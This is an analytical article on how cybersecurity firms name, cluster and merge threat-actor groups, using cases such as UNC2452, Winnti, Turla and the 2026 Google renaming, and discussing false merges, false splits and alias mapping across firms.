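Mandiant's stages are similar. It files new activity under an UNC number. According to Infosecurity Europe, it uses a TEMP label, such as TEMP.Periscope, when it can trace the activity to a coherent group but can't yet state the group's motives with high confidence. Until 2026, the last stage was an APT number for state-sponsored groups or a FIN number for financially motivated ones.

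Microsoft has a single provisional stage, in which it gives an emerging cluster the word "Storm" and a four-digit number, whether the attacker seems to be a government, a criminal or a company that sells hacking services. Before April 2023 the prefix was DEV, for "in development". Microsoft assigns a full name when it has high confidence about the actor's origin or identity, and it aims to know the actor's infrastructure, tools, victims and motive (Microsoft, 2023). It can then merge the cluster into an actor it has already named or combine several clusters into a new one, though some Storm labels may last indefinitely.

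| | Unit 42 | Mandiant | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related activity | CL-STA-0001 | UNC2452 | Storm-0257 |
| One actor, not yet fully identified | TGR-STA-0001 | TEMP.Periscope | Storm-0257 |
| Lasting name | Stately Taurus | APT28, FIN7 (until 2026) | Mint Sandstorm |

Firms can be at different stages in naming the same actor. In August 2025 Unit 42 had a permanent name, White Lynx, for a group that it linked with high confidence to the government of Belarus. The other names it listed for the group included UNC1151 and Storm-0257, which are provisional labels from Mandiant and Microsoft. So a provisional label may mean only that one firm's evidence falls short of its own standard, not that little is known about the attacker.

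Not every cluster needs to become a named group. In the Mandiant article *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, Collier and Ronis (2023) point out that a small organisation that only wants to detect and block attacks may never need more than a set of related indicators. A larger team may want a profile of the attackers to anticipate what they will do. Governments are most likely to need the attackers' identity, because they may want to take political action. Each step takes more staff, data and time than the one before.

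### "Confirmed", "suspected" and "possible"

A label says nothing about how sure the analysts are that a particular intrusion belongs under it. Google, which now owns Mandiant, therefore adds a second judgement. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* defines three terms:

- "Mandiant Confirmed" means full confidence that the activity belongs to the group.
- "Mandiant Suspected" means high or moderate confidence. There may be several overlaps, supported by good information.
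- "Possible Association" means low confidence. The evidence may be a single overlap, a resemblance in common techniques, or something the firm can see only in part.

"Confirmed" requires more than high confidence, and it applies only to the link between the activity and the label. Google can confirm that an intrusion belongs to an UNC cluster without knowing who is behind that cluster.

Customers can choose to see only confirmed activity, which suits someone preparing a public accusation, or to include the weaker links, which is more useful when searching a network for intruders.

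Collier and Ronis think a firm can also be too cautious. If it demands too much evidence before merging clusters, its customers can't act in time. Provisional labels and suspected links help because the firm can publish what it has seen without settling who did it. Collier and Ronis also advise teams to keep their confidence about who the sponsor is separate from their confidence about which group is responsible.

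### UNC2452 and the SolarWinds intrusions

The best-known provisional label is UNC2452. FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, introduced it on 13 December 2020 in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. FireEye used the label for attackers who had inserted malware, which it called SUNBURST, into updates for Orion, a network management program. SolarWinds, which makes Orion, had distributed the updates to its customers.

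FireEye named no government. According to EuRepoC (2024), a European project that records cyber incidents, Reuters attributed the attack to Russia the same day, and specifically to Cozy Bear (which Mandiant called APT29), a group within the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR). The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* followed a day later. On 19 December President Trump played down the Russian link on Twitter, while his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, explicitly blamed Russia.

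Security firms had not settled the attribution. Volexity, another US firm, called the attackers "Dark Halo" and said they were the same as UNC2452, but FireEye had not substantiated that claim. Recorded Future (2020), a threat intelligence company, described the attribution at the end of December as "messy".

The US government became more specific over the next four months. On 5 January 2021 the FBI and three other agencies described the attacker as "likely Russian in origin" in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021). On 15 April the government formally named the SVR in the White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), which gave APT29, Cozy Bear and The Dukes as other names for the agency. The same day, an official told reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration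 Officials on Russia* (2021) that the intelligence agencies had high confidence in this conclusion.

Mandiant kept its label. Almost eight months later, on 6 December 2021, Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues (2021) still wrote of "suspected" Russian actors in *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe*. They also described two more clusters, UNC3004 and UNC2652, linked to UNC2452. As O’Donnell-Welch reported, Mandiant thought it "plausible" that all three were one group but didn't have enough evidence to say so with high confidence.

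Mandiant merged UNC2452 into APT29 in April 2022, about 16 months after the discovery and a year after the government's announcement. Security Solutions Media's *UNC2452 Attacks Traced Back to Russian Espionage Group* (2022) reported that Mandiant had extensively compared UNC2452 with what it knew about APT29, using data it had gathered itself. Mandiant's conclusion matched the government's. It also merged UNC2652 into APT29 that month, and in May it added notes about the UNC2452 merger to its older posts on that group.

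### Why Mandiant waited a year

On 15 April 2021, the government announced with high confidence who was behind the SolarWinds intrusions. Mandiant didn't merge the clusters then because it makes such judgements from its own data. The government may have had intelligence that no company could obtain, such as intercepted messages or human sources, and without that evidence Mandiant couldn't check the conclusion. It had to compare the intrusions with its own records, which can take a long time, as Collier and Ronis note.

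The two may also have meant slightly different things by "APT29". The fact sheet used it as another name for the whole SVR, and the official on the press call used it for a unit within the SVR. Mandiant used it for a set of activity it had tracked since at least 2014. An intelligence agency can have several hacking teams, as the GRU did in 2016. So even if the SVR was certainly responsible for SolarWinds, a different team might have carried out the older activity that Mandiant tracked.

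Mandiant's agreement with the government adds some evidence because Mandiant made a separate check against a different set of records. If it had just adopted the government's conclusion, a reader who cited both would have been counting one judgement twice. The two conclusions still aren't fully independent, because Mandiant's analysts knew the government's answer when they made their comparison, and outsiders can't inspect the data they used.

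CrowdStrike also says it would not accept another organisation's attribution without verifying it independently. When its chief executive, George Kurtz, testified to the Senate intelligence committee about SolarWinds in February 2021, he called the activity StellarParticle, the company's name for the cluster, and didn't attribute it to Russia. Microsoft is less strict, since it defines its actors using its own telemetry, other firms' reports or both.

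The delay probably did little harm to defenders, who had been able to read about UNC2452 since the first day, but it made Mandiant's records harder to use. In 2021, a customer who looked only at the APT29 file would have missed one of the most important operations that Mandiant now attributes to the group.

### Numbers, words and what they reveal

A firm choosing a lasting name decides whether to use a number or a word, and whether to keep the name neutral or include a country or motive. All four combinations exist. TG-4127, which the security firm Secureworks once used for APT28, is a neutral number. FIN7 is a number with a prefix that indicates a financial motive. NOBELIUM, Microsoft's old name for the SolarWinds attackers, is a neutral word, taken from a chemical element. Fancy Bear is made of words, and "Bear" indicates Russia.

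Numbers never run out, and nobody has to think one up, but people forget them. CrowdStrike argues that Mandiant's numbers have become high and hard to remember, and that they mean little to anyone who hasn't read the reports. Secureworks seems to have reached a similar view. It switched from TG-4127 to "Iron Twilight" in 2016, according to Satter and Vicens in *Forest Blizzard vs Fancy Bear*.

Neutral words also cause problems, because a set of them can be too small and the words already have other meanings. CrowdStrike points out that there are only 118 chemical elements, and Microsoft was tracking more than 300 actors by 2023. Phil Neray of the security company CardinalOps complained in The Record's *‘Denim Tsunami’ and ‘Mulberry Typhoon’* that people who searched for Nobelium found articles about the radioactive metal.

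Several large firms now use two words, the second of which shows where the attackers come from or what they want.

| Attackers | CrowdStrike | Microsoft | Unit 42 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | BEAR | Blizzard | Ursa | RELIC |
| Chinese | PANDA | Typhoon | Taurus | CASTLE |
| Iranian | KITTEN | Sandstorm | Serpens | ION |
| Criminal | SPIDER | Tempest | Libra and others | COMET |

CrowdStrike has named groups after animals since 2011. Cloud Security Alliance's *Naming Adversaries and Why It Matters to Your Security Team* explains that a state's hackers get the country's national animal, while politically motivated hackers are JACKALs. The first word identifies the group and often relates to its targets or methods, as with OPERATOR PANDA, which targets telecommunications companies. Not every name is so informative. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says in The Wall Street Journal's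 *Cyber Cops Have a Problem* that he thought of "Fancy Bear", after first considering "Iggy Bear", because he had listened to Iggy Azalea's song "Fancy" on a run.

According to CrowdStrike, its system lets defenders learn something about an attacker's motive from its name, and lets analysts discuss either one group or a whole category, such as SPIDERs. CrowdStrike says analysts can also distinguish between several groups that work for one large agency, such as China's Ministry of State Security, and revise their view of which office a group belongs to without renaming it.

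Microsoft adopted weather terms in April 2023 for much the same purpose. John Lambert, who announced the change, said that security professionals would "instantly have an idea" of the type of attacker. An adjective distinguishes groups within a family that differ in methods, infrastructure or aims, as in Mint Sandstorm and Crimson Sandstorm.

Unit 42 introduced its constellations in 2022 for a different reason. It had previously used whatever name was already common, such as "Sofacy" for APT28, which meant adopting someone else's definition of the group. For example, when Unit 42 wrote about a group that used new malware called PingPull, the best available name was GALLIUM, which Microsoft had defined. This tied Unit 42's assessment to Microsoft's definition, although the two companies had different data. With its own names, Unit 42 can decide for itself which activity belongs to a group.

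### How APT28 became LAKE RELIC

Google had two naming systems. Mandiant used numbers, such as APT28, while Google's Threat Analysis Group used names, such as FROZENLAKE for the same group. The teams now work together and began replacing both systems on 24 July 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) argues that tracking attackers shouldn't be "an exercise in memorization" and that numbers give defenders too little context.

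APT28 became LAKE RELIC, and APT29, which the other team called ICECAP, became ICE RELIC. Google prefers a first word that earlier reports have used. If there isn't one, it generates a word at random to avoid bias, and its analysts check it. The second word gives the attacker's origin, motive or type of activity, whichever Google considers most useful for defence.

After the change, some of the names also link a group to a state. "RELIC" means Russia, which the name "APT28" didn't indicate. APT28's link to Russia has been well supported since the indictments of 2018.

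Ten of the 36 groups in Google's published list of new names came straight from provisional labels, six from TEMP labels and four from UNC numbers. TEMP.Vermin, for instance, became VERMIN RELIC. If TEMP still meant that Mandiant was unsure of a group's motives, Google must either have become more confident about the TEMP groups or stopped making the distinction. Google didn't explain which in its announcement. Provisional labels can also become semi-permanent. UNC1088 kept its number until Google had issued more than 5,000 later ones.

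Google still uses UNC numbers for clusters in the early stages of investigation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (2026), published four weeks after the change, describes several clusters as Russian but still calls one of them UNC6293, so Google evidently needed to know more than the country before naming that cluster.

### Objections to memorable names

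Jen Easterly and Ciaran Martin, who formerly led the US and British cybersecurity agencies, object that such names glamorise attackers. In Just Security's *Call Them What They Are*, they complain that headlines about the 2016 DNC break-in were about Fancy Bear rather than Russian intelligence officers. If names have to be memorable, they suggest "Weak Weasel" or "Doofus Dingo". They want people to name the country when the attribution is clear.

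They also argue that the names can mislead. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon have similar names because Microsoft attributes both to China. But Salt Typhoon gathers intelligence from telecommunications companies, while Volt Typhoon threatens to disrupt American infrastructure, so defenders need to respond to them very differently.

This is a fair criticism of names that put the country first, but a weaker argument for simply saying "China", which would not distinguish the two groups. CrowdStrike defends code names for this reason, saying they let analysts be more specific than naming a country would. The complaint about glamour is easier to accept, since a dull name would identify a group just as well as a flattering one. Nobody seems to have measured whether the names affect attackers or the public.

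Easterly and Martin think the names are partly marketing, because a memorable name reminds people of the company that coined it. Researchers said much the same in Axios' *Cyber firms explain their ongoing hacker group name game* (2022), and added that a firm gains prestige when its name for a group catches on. Five major firms replied that they would have different names even without their marketing departments. Both accounts can be true, because firms with different data need separate labels for their clusters, but that need doesn't explain why they choose memorable labels such as kittens and pandas.

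A more practical difficulty is that some groups fit two categories. Mike Parkin of the security company Vulcan Cyber asked in The Record whether Microsoft would classify a ransomware group in Iran by its country or its financial motive. A bank that saw only the name of Unit 42's Slow Pisces, for instance, might underestimate the danger. "Pisces" stands for North Korea, and Unit 42 introduced its country names for espionage groups. But Unit 42 says the group's main task since 2020 has been to raise money for the regime, and the group reportedly stole more than $1 billion in 2023.

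Names that include an attribution can also become wrong. CrowdStrike can move a BEAR from one Russian agency to another without renaming it, but if analysts decide that the group isn't Russian, they have to rename it or keep a false name. A neutral label wouldn't have to change, which is a good reason to keep one until the evidence about the country is strong, even if analysts are already sure they are tracking a single group.

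Most of the renaming described here was not prompted by new evidence. Mandiant gave the Russian group Sandworm the name APT44 in *Unearthing APT44* (Roncone, Black and colleagues, April 2024), and Google replaced that name with SANDWORM RELIC a little over two years later. After a change like this, readers have to connect old reports with new ones. Unit 42 decided not to rewrite its earlier articles, because so many other reports referred to them, but it gives the former name when it uses a new one. Microsoft published a file that matches its old names with its new ones. Google keeps the old names searchable, and the first sentence of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *COLD RELIC* (17 November 2026) gives COLD RELIC's two former labels, COLDRIVER and UNC4057.

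## False merges and false splits

When analysts group intrusions by actor, they can mistake the work of two actors for that of one, which is a false merge, or the work of one actor for that of two, which is a false split. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A firm that requires more evidence before joining clusters will make fewer false merges but more false splits.

### Counting the errors in pairs

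Analysts can measure both errors by comparing intrusions in pairs. Pairwise precision is the share of pairs they put in the same cluster that actually come from the same actor. Pairwise recall is the share of pairs from the same actor that they put in the same cluster.

Suppose actor A made six intrusions and actor B made four. The ten intrusions form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. In 21 of these pairs, the same actor made both intrusions (15 pairs for A and 6 for B). The other 24 each combine one of A's intrusions with one of B's.

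| How the analysts sort the ten intrusions | Pairs declared | Pairs that are right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten in one cluster | 45 | 21 | 47% | 100% |
| A split into two threes, B whole | 12 | 12 | 100% | 57% |
| One of B's intrusions filed with A's six | 24 | 18 | 75% | 86% |

The single cluster includes every true pair, but more than half of its pairs are false. Splitting A creates no false pairs but leaves out the nine true pairs that connect its two halves. In the last row, one misplaced intrusion lowers both scores because it adds six false pairs with A's intrusions and removes three true pairs with the rest of B's.

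Large clusters dominate this measure. Wrongly merging a cluster of 60 intrusions with one of 40 creates 2,400 false pairs, while wrongly merging two single intrusions creates one. A firm could therefore score well overall and still handle its small clusters badly. One bad link can also create many false pairs. In the alias lists studied by Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador in *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (2025), removing a single doubtful link eliminated almost 35% of the pairs in the largest group of names.

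Unlike the scoring used for ADAPT, pairwise recall penalises splitting one group's files between two clusters. But calculating it requires knowing who carried out each intrusion, so a firm can do this only for solved cases, which may have been the easier ones.

### A tool used by several groups

In autumn 2011 the Russian security firm Kaspersky began investigating a trojan that had reached players of an online game through the game's official update server. Kaspersky's *Winnti. More than just a game* describes attacks on at least 35 companies, mostly in the games industry. The attackers stole digital certificates from some game companies and used them to sign malware for attacks on others. Kaspersky kept Symantec's name for the malware, Winnti, and called the people behind it "the Winnti group".

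Because the group and its malware were both called Winnti, it was easy to assume that anyone using the malware belonged to the group. Kaspersky had already found evidence that the group's resources were circulating more widely, as certificates stolen from game companies had turned up in an attack on South Korean social networks and in attacks on Tibetan and Uyghur activists. Kaspersky thought other Chinese groups were probably responsible and had got the certificates from the Winnti group, either through close contacts or by buying them. If so, a stolen certificate was poor evidence of who had carried out an attack. But according to *What even is Winnti?*, a history of the label by the threat intelligence analyst Gordon, the security firm Cylance used stolen certificates in 2016 to link another set of attacks to Winnti.

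In January 2017, Microsoft separated two groups, BARIUM and LEAD, by how they broke in. BARIUM got to know its victims on social media and then sent them malicious documents or shortcuts. LEAD usually emailed the Winnti installer or guessed server passwords. BARIUM mostly attacked games and internet companies, while LEAD stole industrial secrets. According to Microsoft's description, reproduced in the open attacker catalogue MISP, BARIUM used Winnti only in the later stages of an intrusion. An analyst who compared only those stages would have missed much of the difference between the groups.

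Three months later, Trend Micro again attributed the activity to a single group, relying partly on domain registrations. The security firm ProtectWise also put LEAD, BARIUM and several others under a "Winnti umbrella". According to Security Affairs, ProtectWise linked this umbrella to Chinese state intelligence. That would give them a common sponsor but not make them a single group, since one sponsor can direct several.

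ESET (2019) accepted that several groups might be using the malware but treated them all as possible subgroups of one Winnti Group, because it had no evidence that they were completely isolated from each other. This standard is too strict. Analysts will rarely be able to show complete isolation, because even separate groups may share suppliers or swap tools. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for the EU's institutions, judged it highly likely that several groups had used the malware.

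Gordon considers the label Winnti useless and counts at least 15 other names that writers have linked to it, some of which probably refer to separate groups. Analysts still don't agree on the boundaries between the groups, though Malpedia now lists LEAD, BARIUM and Winnti as names for one group, APT41. But shared malware alone can't show that the same group carried out two intrusions, just as a shared base model can't show that the same developer made two AI models.

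### Working through another group's servers

Turla is a Russian group that the US government attributes to the Federal Security Service (FSB). It has long used a hidden program called Snake to spy on governments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found two more tools, Neuron and Nautilus, on networks that also contained Snake. In several cases they had arrived after Snake. The NCSC's *Turla group using Neuron and Nautilus tools alongside Snake malware* (November 2017) therefore treated them as part of Turla's wider campaign.

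Turla was using the tools, but they weren't its own. The NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), produced with the US National Security Agency, concluded that both were very likely Iranian. Investigators had found the tools on the systems of additional victims, many of them in the Middle East, and some of those victims had no trace of Snake. On some machines, someone using an IP address associated with Iranian groups had apparently installed the tool before Turla's servers connected to it.

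Turla had broken into the Iranian operators' own systems and taken lists of victims, passwords and the code needed to build the tools. It also scanned addresses in at least 35 countries for another Iranian backdoor. A log from one victim listed more than 3,500 addresses. The NCSC inferred that Turla didn't know exactly where the Iranians had installed their backdoors, which would be odd if the two groups were cooperating.

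This could have caused errors in both directions. An analyst who thought Neuron belonged to Turla would have attributed Iranian intrusions to Turla. An analyst who knew the tool was Iranian might have blamed Iran for Turla's intrusions. When the NCSC announced its findings, it said victims would have thought their attackers were Iranian. Investigators had to know who was controlling the tool at each point to attribute the intrusions correctly.

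Turla used tools or infrastructure belonging to at least six other actors in seven years, according to Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists earlier cases, including Turla's use of a Kazakhstan-based group's backdoor in 2022.

From November 2022, Microsoft saw Turla inside servers run by Storm-0156, a Pakistan-based cluster. In August 2024, Turla downloaded its own malware onto a victim's computer through a backdoor that Storm-0156 had installed in March. Evidence from that computer alone would have suggested one continuous intrusion. But Microsoft's partner Black Lotus Labs saw traffic from Storm-0156's servers to servers that Turla was known to use. Attackers can also plant misleading traces, and Microsoft thinks Turla may have chosen file names like Storm-0156's to pass for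 that group.

### Access passed from one group to another

Two groups can also share a victim by agreement. In *The Rise of Collaborative Tactics Among China-aligned Cyber Espionage Campaigns*, published in October 2025, Trend Micro describes a case in which a group it calls Earth Estries apparently let another, Earth Naga, into a network it had already penetrated. Trend Micro calls this arrangement "Premier Pass".

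On 22 January 2025, Earth Estries probably broke into a web server at a government agency in Southeast Asia and installed CrowDoor, a backdoor that Trend Micro associates with the group. ShadowPad, a backdoor used by several Chinese groups, began to appear on the agency's network on 18 March, and one copy arrived through a CrowDoor session on 27 March.

Trend Micro says that analysts normally attribute every stage of such a chain to one group. In this case, the ShadowPad program's control server was connected to infrastructure that Trend Micro already associated with Earth Naga. Without that connection, it would have been reasonable to attribute both programs to one group, since one had delivered the other. Trend Micro had seen the same combination at a retail company in November 2024.

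Trend Micro now considers collaboration the more plausible explanation if three conditions hold:

1. There is no sign that one group hijacked the other's access.
2. The second group's malware arrives in the same process or network session as the first group's.
3. The analysts cannot attribute the later malware or its control server to the first group.

The first condition is hard to check. Turla, for example, broke into the other attackers' servers, and a firm monitoring only the victim's network would probably have seen none of this. The third condition depends on earlier clustering, because there would have been no handover if Earth Estries and Earth Naga were one actor. Trend Micro keeps them apart because their methods have historically been very different, and it had previously attributed their shared tools to a common supplier. The evidence for collaboration is fairly good but comes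 from few cases.

A causal link, such as one program installing another, is still strong evidence that two events are connected, but it doesn't establish that the same people were responsible for both. Trend Micro suggests recording each group's role, with Earth Estries as the provider of access and Earth Naga as the user of that access. This records the connection without merging the groups.

### A criminal name with changing users

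Criminals often name themselves and have commercial reasons for the names they choose. Check Point points out that victims are more likely to pay a gang they know has leaked data before. A gang may also drop its name after sanctions or police attention, then carry on with much the same people and tools. Analysts who rely on names could therefore merge unrelated criminals who share a name or split a gang that has changed its name.

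ShinyHunters shows how a false merge can happen. People have used the name since 2020 to sell or ransom stolen data, and it stayed in use after a US court sentenced one member, Sébastien Raoult, to prison in January 2024. In 2025, companies that had lost data from their Salesforce customer databases received demands from people calling themselves ShinyHunters. The shared name made it easy to assume that one established gang had both stolen the data and demanded the money.

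Google recorded the two steps separately, using UNC6040 for the callers who tricked employees into granting access and UNC6240 for the extortion, which sometimes followed months later. Someone else could have taken over the data in that time, and Google thought the extortionists had probably used the name to increase the pressure on victims. Although the two labels don't prove that different people were involved, they let analysts join the clusters later if they find shared infrastructure or other evidence, without relying on a signature on a ransom demand.

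Check Point notes that many unrelated criminals may use the same leaked program for building ransomware. A private set of tools that moves from one brand to another is better evidence that the same people are behind both.

### One actor in two files

False splits attract less attention than false merges, perhaps because a missing link is harder to notice than a wrong one. Mandiant cautiously tracked UNC2452 and APT29 separately for about 16 months before merging them. If the merger was right, Mandiant had until then missed a true link between each intrusion it filed under UNC2452 and each one it filed under APT29.

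Analysts may wrongly split one group into two by motive, because spies and thieves usually want different things. CERT-EU said that security firms had given the users of Winnti several names partly to separate crime from espionage. Its list includes Wicked Spider and Wicked Panda. In CrowdStrike's naming system, "Spider" means a criminal group and "Panda" means a Chinese state group. But Malpedia lists both names under APT41, which FireEye described as a group that carried out both crime and espionage.

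Symantec's *Jewelbug* gives stronger evidence of mixed motives. It describes a Chinese group that spied on foreign governments and militaries while running cryptocurrency frauds against Chinese-speaking victims. Symantec found that the same small team ran both operations from one control panel and recorded the victims of both in one database. Analysts who required matching motives would have wrongly split this group in two.

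### Warning signs and ways to undo a merger

A cluster that depends on one shared tool may be a false merge. Analysts can test it by removing the tool from the comparison and checking whether anything else still connects the intrusions. They could also look for a single link whose removal would split the cluster in two, as Roa and colleagues did in their network of names. When a tool is known to be shared, a provisional label is safer. Trend Micro, for example, gave a set of newly discovered ShadowPad attacks the temporary label SHADOW-EARTH-053 rather than adding them to an existing group.

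A sudden change of method or aim is another warning sign, though a single group may have made the change. When ESET obtained the final stage of an attack on game companies, it expected a spying tool but found a cryptocurrency miner. ESET suggested that the group might be paying for its servers this way, but could not rule out a subgroup motivated by profit. Jewelbug shows that one team can both spy and make money, so analysts should re-examine a cluster after such a change before deciding whether to divide it.

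Analysts should also record evidence that doesn't fit. Kaspersky found Chinese text in the Winnti attackers' tools but also saw that one attacker was using a Korean version of Windows. It published both facts and concluded that the attackers might not all be Chinese speakers. Symantec's *Waterbug* sets out four possible explanations for an attack in which Turla apparently used an Iranian group's server, along with the evidence against some of them. One explanation was that the password-stealing program involved had belonged to the Iranians all along. Symantec thought this unlikely, partly because the only other known use of the program involved one of Turla's tools.

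The same investigation shows how one attribution can affect the next. Symantec believed that only Turla used a certain method of packing malware, partly because it had found the method on a program that installed Neuron. Four months later the NCSC announced that Neuron was very likely Iranian. This weakened the argument based on Neuron, and anyone who had relied on it needed to know. Symantec's conclusion may well have been right anyway, since Turla could build its own copies of Neuron and there was other evidence.

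A firm should keep the original events even after it merges two clusters, recording each event's date, tools, servers and original cluster label, and the reason for every later move. When the NCSC corrected its account of Neuron, it published indicators that investigators could check against historic data from old Turla or Iranian cases. Investigators who had kept the connection records could work out who had been controlling the tool, which they could not do from a combined profile of "Turla's tools" alone. If a merger turns out to be wrong, the firm also has to review any intrusions that it added to the cluster afterwards.

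Published mistakes need correcting too. ProtectWise updated two posts about the "Winnti group" to explain that they were specifically about LEAD. Gordon recommends such corrections, and advises analysts to check with the firm that coined a name what the name covers before using it. If their own cluster differs, they should give it their own name and explain why.

### Which error costs more

A false split usually harms defenders more than a false merge, because a defender who has only half of an attacker's record will search for only half of the known tools and servers. Roa and colleagues give an extreme example in which four names for one supposed group had links to 6 malware families, while the larger set of 81 names that included them had links to 321. Some of that gain is probably false, because the larger sets of names contain mistaken links. Still, searching for a few irrelevant programs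 generally does less harm than missing the one that is on the network.

One exception is when two actors are in the same network. Defenders who believe they face one intruder may remove that group's tools, close its way in and stop looking. In the Premier Pass case, that could have left Earth Naga's backdoor running. Microsoft similarly warns that when one actor has compromised an organisation, another may have come in through the same opening.

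In a public accusation, a false merge does more harm than a false split. Suppose investigators can prove that actor A carried out one of the ten intrusions in the earlier example. If all ten are in one cluster, they will also blame A for the four that B committed. If they have split A's six into two clusters of three, they will accuse A of only three, which is incomplete but true. A government that accuses the wrong country may impose sanctions on it or damage relations with it, and a later correction may not repair the harm.

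Labels such as Google's "confirmed" and "suspected" let one set of records serve both purposes.

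## Matching the names that different organisations use

When two firms write about attackers under different names, readers need to know whether both names refer to the same group. Most published answers are aliases, which are other names said to refer to the same group. A wrong alias is a false merge between firms. It can do more damage than a false merge inside one firm, because each name may already have a long list of other aliases, which then get merged too.

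### Why two firms' groups rarely match exactly

Security firms watch different parts of the internet. CrowdStrike points out that a telecoms company and a content delivery network (a business that stores copies of websites near their users) may see an attack from similar positions and can easily match their findings, while a smartphone maker may see something quite different. Roa and colleagues add that an intrusion happens in one place at one time, so a firm that wasn't collecting data there at the time can't later check what another firm saw.

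Firms also draw the boundaries of a group differently. Suppose one actor breaks into 20 organisations. Firm A sees 12 of the intrusions and files them all under the name X. Firm B sees nine, four of which A has also seen. B wants stronger evidence, so it files only six under the name Y, including three that A has seen, and leaves the other three under provisional labels. X and Y refer to the same actor, but only three of the 15 intrusions filed under either name appear under both. The two firms' profiles of the group may therefore list different tools and victims, although neither firm has made a mistake.

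Neither firm can see this from its own records. Sophos' *threat intelligence executive report volume 2025 number 4* (2025) says that firms can match names when they observe the same activity, which in this example means the three shared intrusions. Google Threat Intelligence Group, however, thinks direct comparisons between two firms' groups are "rarely possible".

### Four relations that look like aliases

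Two names can be related in at least four ways, and only some of these let an analyst reason from one name to the next.

| Relation | What it claims | Example | What follows along a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as | Both names refer to one actor | Secret Blizzard and VENOMOUS BEAR | If A is B and B is C, then A is C |
| Part of | A larger group includes all of a cluster's activity | UNC2452 and APT29 | Two parts of one group still have different contents |
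| Overlaps with | Some of the activity under one name also belongs under the other | The Winnti group and BARIUM | Nothing. A and C may have no activity in common |
| Formerly | A firm replaced one name with another on a certain date | LAKE RELIC, formerly APT28 | The names match if the firm kept the same boundary |

A list that records all four as "alias" omits the link's direction, extent and date. For example, Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* lists Cozy Bear, APT29 and UNC2452 as names other firms might use for the actor Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. That is enough for a reader who has just come across one of the names. But an analyst who treats UNC2452 and APT29 as interchangeable might attribute APT29's older operations to UNC2452, or overlook that Mandiant tracked the two separately until April 2022.

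A new name listed as "formerly" another can cover slightly different activity from the old one. LAKE RELIC, for example, may not quite match either of its old names, APT28 and FROZENLAKE, because the two Google teams that used them had probably not grouped exactly the same activity together.

Journalists can also mistake a loose relation between two names for a match without noticing. In a press release of 2 June 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) said that Secret Blizzard and VENOMOUS BEAR, two names for Turla, refer to the same adversary. It said only that Volt Typhoon and VANGUARD PANDA are both Chinese state-sponsored actors, which is true of dozens of groups. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reported that the second pair were one group. That doesn't follow from the sentence in the press release, though it may well be right, since heise's *APT and cybercrime gangs* found the two names matched in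 the table that CrowdStrike published with the announcement.

### A map of 3,287 names

*Hesperus is Phosphorus*, by Roa and colleagues, is the largest public study of the problem. The title refers to the Greek names for the evening star and the morning star, which both turned out to be the planet Venus. The researchers extracted 3,287 names for attackers from 13,371 reports in 15 sources. They also collected eight mappings, which are lists that match a group's main name with its aliases.

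The researchers first had to standardise the spelling. One group appeared as both "Kimsuky" and "Kimsuki", another as "The Mask" and "Mask", and a third as "apt32", "APT 32" and "APT-32". Their program removed spaces and punctuation, capitalised every letter and applied rules for common variations, such as an added "Group" or "Gang". It then linked 1,307 names, across 17 naming systems, to the firms that had coined them. The other 1,980 names, about 60%, had no identifiable owner.

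The program then built a graph, a network in which each name is a point and a line connects two names if any of the eight mappings gives one as an alias of the other. Names that an unbroken chain of lines connects form an alias cluster, which is presumably one attacker. The 3,287 names fell into 977 of these clusters:

- 62% contained a single name.
- 90% contained four names or fewer.
- 2%, or about 20 clusters, contained 15 or more.

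Judging by the recorded aliases, the proliferation of names therefore affects a small number of groups. But some of the roughly 600 names without an alias could be false splits, meaning that they refer to the same attackers as other names on the list and nobody has noticed the match. The graph can't show how many, because it contains only the links that somebody has already claimed.

Roa and colleagues then looked at which clusters had the most names. They used Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which measures only how closely their rankings match.

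| Compared with the number of names in a cluster | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Reports mentioning any of the names | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Firms that have published reports on the group | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Years in which firms have studied the group | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| World regions attacked | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Industries attacked | 0.71 | 0.27 |

The more that firms write about a group, the more names it has, which makes sense because each new firm tends to add its own name and may change it later. Groups that firms have studied for longer also have more names, though the number doesn't rise steadily with time. The results for regions and industries are much less convincing, because a few extreme cases probably account for the high Pearson correlations.

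False aliases may also inflate the correlation of 0.92. The researchers counted a report if it mentioned any name in the cluster, so a false alias that joins two clusters adds together both their names and their reports, even if the two groups are unrelated. The Spearman correlation of 0.83 is less sensitive to a few very large clusters, which suggests that the relationship is real but that 0.92 may overstate it.

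Most groups had one name in the early 2000s and fewer than three in 2025. A handful acquired between 10 and 20 names from 2012 to 2018, and later more than 30. A single firm can also use several names for related activity. Mandiant used UNC2630, TEMP.Bottle and APT5, and in 2026 Google renamed APT5 as BASALT CASTLE. Roa and colleagues accept that old provisional labels have to stay on record, because they are often the only way to connect an early report with a later one.

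### One link and 45,600 pairs

The largest cluster contained 514 names. If every alias means "same as", all 514 names must refer to the same attacker. That makes 514 × 513 / 2 = 131,841 pairs of matching names, most of which nobody has claimed directly.

One part of this cluster includes the North Korean groups Lazarus and Andariel, along with operations that researchers usually link to them. The other part includes many names associated with the Chinese military. Only one line joined the two parts, connecting Operation Dark Seoul on the North Korean side to BRONZE EDISON on the Chinese side. It came from a profile by the security firm Secureworks that lists Dark Seoul as another name for BRONZE EDISON.

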